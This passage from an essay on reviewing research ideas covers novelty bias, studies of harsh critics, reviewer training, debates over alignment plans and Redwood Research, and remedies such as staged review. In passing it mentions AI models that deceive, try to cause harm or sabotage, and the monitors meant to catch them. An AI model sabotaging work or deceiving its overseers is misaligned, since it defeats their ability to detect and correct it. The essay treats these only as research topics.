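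A gap in the data could have exaggerated the preference for novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published versions, so they left out rejected papers they couldn't trace to another journal. These made up nearly half of the rejections at *Cell*. If journals everywhere turn down the strangest papers, those papers would be missing from the analysis.

Still, bias isn't needed to explain the contrast with grant proposals. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom, which starts from the point that an idea can surprise people only if they thought it unlikely. A paper has results that can change their minds, while a proposal doesn't. Suppose reviewers give a new method for detecting deceptive AI a 10% chance of working. They should give the proposal a low score if they are asked whether it will succeed. If an experiment then produces a result that is 20 times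 as likely if the method works as if it doesn't, they should raise their estimate to 69% and may well find the paper exciting. These reviewers will seem hostile to novelty before the experiment and keen on it afterwards, even though both judgements are reasonable.

A reviewer who says "This probably won't work" may be right, but a project with a 10% chance of success can still be the best choice if success would matter a great deal and a small test could rule it out in a week. Reviewers who judge a project only by its chance of success are making a mistake, even if their forecast is accurate.

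### Whether criticism makes the critic look clever

In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), the psychologist Teresa Amabile tested whether people think more highly of negative reviewers. According to the journalist Clive Thompson, quoted in The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two book reviews in *The New York Times*. The same critic had written both, but Amabile removed the name and reworded the reviews to make them positive or negative.

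Readers considered the negative reviewer more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive one, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful. Readers also liked the negative reviewer less.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, and later work on consumer reviews suggests the opposite. In *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) ran twelve studies in which people read positive or negative reviews of products such as blenders, wine and hiking trails. In one study, 347 students rated a reviewer who gave a blender one star as less credible on average (3.60) than a reviewer who gave it five (4.31), an effect size of about 0.7. The difference was in the same direction in all the studies, although in one it was not statistically significant.

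Kim and Goodman argue that negative reviewers lose credibility because people expect most reviews to be positive. To test this, they compared products that people expect to like, such as chocolates, with services they expect to dislike, such as public parking. The negative reviewer's disadvantage was 0.67 points for the products but only 0.03 for the services.

This could explain part of the conflict with Amabile, if people expect book critics to be demanding. The two studies also measured different things. Credibility includes trustworthiness, and people can think a critic clever without trusting them. But expectations can't explain the whole conflict, because when Kim and Goodman's participants expected negative reviews, critics only stopped losing credibility and had no clear advantage over people who gave praise. Readers of a public critique in alignment usually expect objections, so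 harshness may improve a critic's reputation less than Amabile's result suggests.

People may criticise more when they want to look clever, whether or not it has that effect. *Brilliant and Benevolent* (Berg, 2020) describes two experiments by Amabile and Glazebrook in which people judged others' work more negatively when they felt intellectually insecure or expected a higher-status audience. In another experiment, reported by Inverse, people trying to appear smart rated a film and an essay lower than people trying to be liked did.

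A new fellow who presents a critique to a room of senior researchers is in nearly the situation that Amabile and Glazebrook created. Berg calls the temptation to attack ideas a "cruelty incentive" and points out that it takes much less effort to gain status by attacking an idea than by developing one.

Newcomers may also feel some pressure in the opposite direction. Foster School of Business' *The Star Rating Nobody Wants to Leave* describes experiments in which people expected a reviewer to seem less warm if they posted a negative review early in their history, but not if they posted the same review later. A fellow in the first week might therefore hold back a good objection to avoid seeming unfriendly, then exaggerate a weak one in front of a mentor a month later. Programmes can reduce both problems by assessing whether an objection is correct and how much it matters, as Cooper and colleagues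 do, so that critics gain nothing from their tone.

### What practice does to later judgment

The *BMJ* trial of reviewer training is the closest thing to a direct test of the third claim. The trained groups found about one more planted error than the control group. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, with 92% and 84% doing so in the two trained groups, compared with 76% in the control group.

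The trained reviewers were right to be stricter, because the papers contained nine major errors. But since every test paper was badly flawed, we can't tell whether they would also have rejected more sound papers. They would have if training had taught them that a good reviewer is severe, but should not have if it had only helped them notice real errors. Including a few papers with no planted errors would have distinguished these explanations. Fellowships that plant faults in research plans should likewise leave some plans unaltered and count how often fellows reject them.

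The training was also brief, and years of reviewing might have different effects. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007) describes an analysis by Callaham and Tercier of 2,856 reviews by 306 experienced reviewers at a medical journal. The better reviewers tended to be less than ten years out of training or to work at a teaching hospital. This gives no reason to think long practice improves reviews. However, the analysis compared different people instead of following the same ones over time, and it measured the quality of reviews, not how harsh they were.

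Knowledge of a subject can make people stricter without any practice in critique. In the medical grant competition, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest and most distant reviewers differed by about one point out of ten, and differences in quality can't explain this because Boudreau and colleagues had assigned the proposals at random. They think experts notice more problems. Ranking the proposals by the closest experts' scores moved each one by an average of 32 places out of 150, so the experts weren't just lowering every score by the same amount, though some of that movement is noise because individual scores vary a lot.

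If a fellow approves fewer ideas in week ten than in week one, critique exercises may not be the cause, because the fellow has also spent those weeks learning what others have tried, reading about failed experiments and talking to mentors. To isolate the effect of critique, a programme would need a comparison group that learned the same material without critiquing anyone's work. Berg's circus study is weak evidence that a career of judging could do harm, but it too compared different people.

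So the evidence that training can make reviewers stricter is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes them too strict is weak.

### Harsh review of alignment plans

Alignment researchers have argued about this mostly from experience. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that most plans for making AI safe avoid the central difficulty. He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than the good behaviour people have trained into it. A method could then work well for years and fail when the AI becomes far more capable. Soares asked how each of a series of plans, including work on eliciting latent knowledge and Nanda's theories of impact for interpretability, would deal with this problem.

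The case for severe critique is strongest when many plans depend on the same unsolved step. A kind reviewer can praise each of ten plans for its modest contribution and never mention that all ten take a solution to that step for granted. People can then believe that the field is making progress in many directions.

Soares's question is less helpful for choosing between projects. A reviewer who believes that almost every plan misses the main problem will give almost all of them a low score. Giving every plan 2 out of 10 results in an AUC of 0.5 and doesn't help the fellow, who still has to pick one. A plan can also be worth four months without addressing the hardest part of alignment. The study of AI monitors wouldn't show how to control an AI far more capable than people, but it could help a company catch sabotage next year. Researchers also disagree about whether the difficulty is as central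 as Soares thinks, so learners who adopt his standard are also accepting his forecast about this.

In 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood Research, complaining that it had produced too little for its funding and had too few senior machine learning researchers. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, replied that their method would make any ambitious programme look bad early on.

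A criticism should change a reader's mind more when it applies to failures much more often than to successes. Suppose one ambitious programme in ten eventually succeeds. If 80% of the successes and 95% of the failures have little to show after two years, a lack of results should lower a programme's estimated chance of success only from 10% to 8.6%. A fault found in 20% of the successes and 60% of the failures should lower it from 10% to 3.6%. Critics can test their own objections by asking whether the same complaint would have fitted programmes that later did well.

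Researchers whose programme will never succeed can also give Steinhardt's answer every year. The answer is good only if they have said in advance what they expect to achieve by when, and what would persuade them to stop. Redwood's history partly supports both sides. Redwood later became best known for AI control, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Its early output was therefore a poor guide to its later work, but it also moved on from the projects that the critics were judging.

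Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes about research and reasoning, discusses a much earlier stage in her essay *Butterfly Ideas*. She values how good some of her friends are at attacking arguments, but says they can destroy an idea before it has time to develop. She compares this to crushing a butterfly and then citing its broken wings as proof that it could never fly. Her solution is to tell these friends that she has a butterfly idea, so that they explore it with her for a while before trying to break it.

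Research on creativity gives some support for this. Berg notes that the most creative finished ideas often start out incoherent and not very creative, so a reviewer who judges the first version will reject some of the best. He also cites evidence that feedback helps creativity more when it is positive and informative than when it is negative and controlling. However, most incoherent ideas never become good, so people who shield all of them from criticism for long will spend most of their time on ideas that a single objection would have ruled out.

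These positions conflict less than they appear to, because a bad idea does more harm the more people invest in it. Someone who explores one for twenty minutes loses very little and may find the flaw unaided, while someone who spends a fellowship on it loses four months. A mentor can reasonably play along at first and ask Soares's question a few days later, before the fellow commits to the project. But the fellow's attachment to the idea isn't a good reason for the mentor to stay gentle.

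### Remedies

One remedy, proposed by Berg, is for reviewers to come up with their own ideas before judging anyone else's. His experiment couldn't separate better judgment from a greater liking for novelty, and his circus results have the same weakness. Creators liked all the acts more than managers did, and people who liked the acts more also predicted the audience's reactions more accurately, especially for the most novel acts. But managers had been undervaluing these acts, so any increase in enthusiasm would have made their predictions more accurate. Programmes that try the exercise should therefore check reviewers' forecasts against results.

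Reviewers can also state the best version of an idea before criticising it. Berg cites research by McIntosh and colleagues suggesting that people evaluate ideas more accurately when they try to anticipate both good and bad outcomes. For the proposal to work out how a tiny network does arithmetic, a reviewer might write that it could produce a method for checking explanations, which researchers could then test on larger models. The reviewer then has a specific claim to doubt. But the reviewer may have invented that best version. If the fellow has no plans to test larger models, the reviewer has approved a project that nobody is going to do. As with any restatement, the author should check it before the reviewer goes on to judge the idea.

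Reviewing early ideas separately from later work isn't enough to solve Van Nostrand's problem. Boudreau and colleagues had already split their competition into two stages. In the first, researchers submitted only hypotheses and approaches, and the best twelve won $2,500 each. The second offered $1 million for research based on the winning ideas. Highly novel proposals got their low scores in the first stage, which was meant for early ideas but still required reviewers to rate each proposal's impact before there was any evidence.

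Early reviewers probably need different questions as well as a separate stage. A programme could ask them which test of the idea would take the least work, and what result would justify another month on it, instead of how much impact the idea will have. Even a reviewer with severe doubts can answer these questions usefully. Later reviewers can then be as harsh as they like, because the fellow should have test results to respond with. In both stages, reviewers should record their scores before seeing anyone else's, and the programme should keep those original scores. Lane and colleagues' results suggest that otherwise one low score could lead several reviewers to look for faults.

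Asking critics to propose repairs would give them practice at more than finding faults. A fellow who writes "the monitor study ignores false alarms" has found a serious fault. Having to add "hold the false alarm rate at 1% and compare how much sabotage each monitor catches" makes the fellow work out whether the fault is fatal, and gives the author something to do next. It is also harder to look clever with little effort, because others can criticise a bad repair as easily as a bad plan.

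A rule that every objection must come with a solution needs an exception for faults that nobody knows how to fix. Breakers in the ELK contest didn't have to fix the proposals they broke, and their counterexamples were valuable partly because no easy fix existed. If a programme has no such exception, its fellows will learn to report missing baselines and stay silent about a threat model that makes no sense. They should be free to write "I don't see a fix", provided they say which assumption would have to be false for the plan to work.
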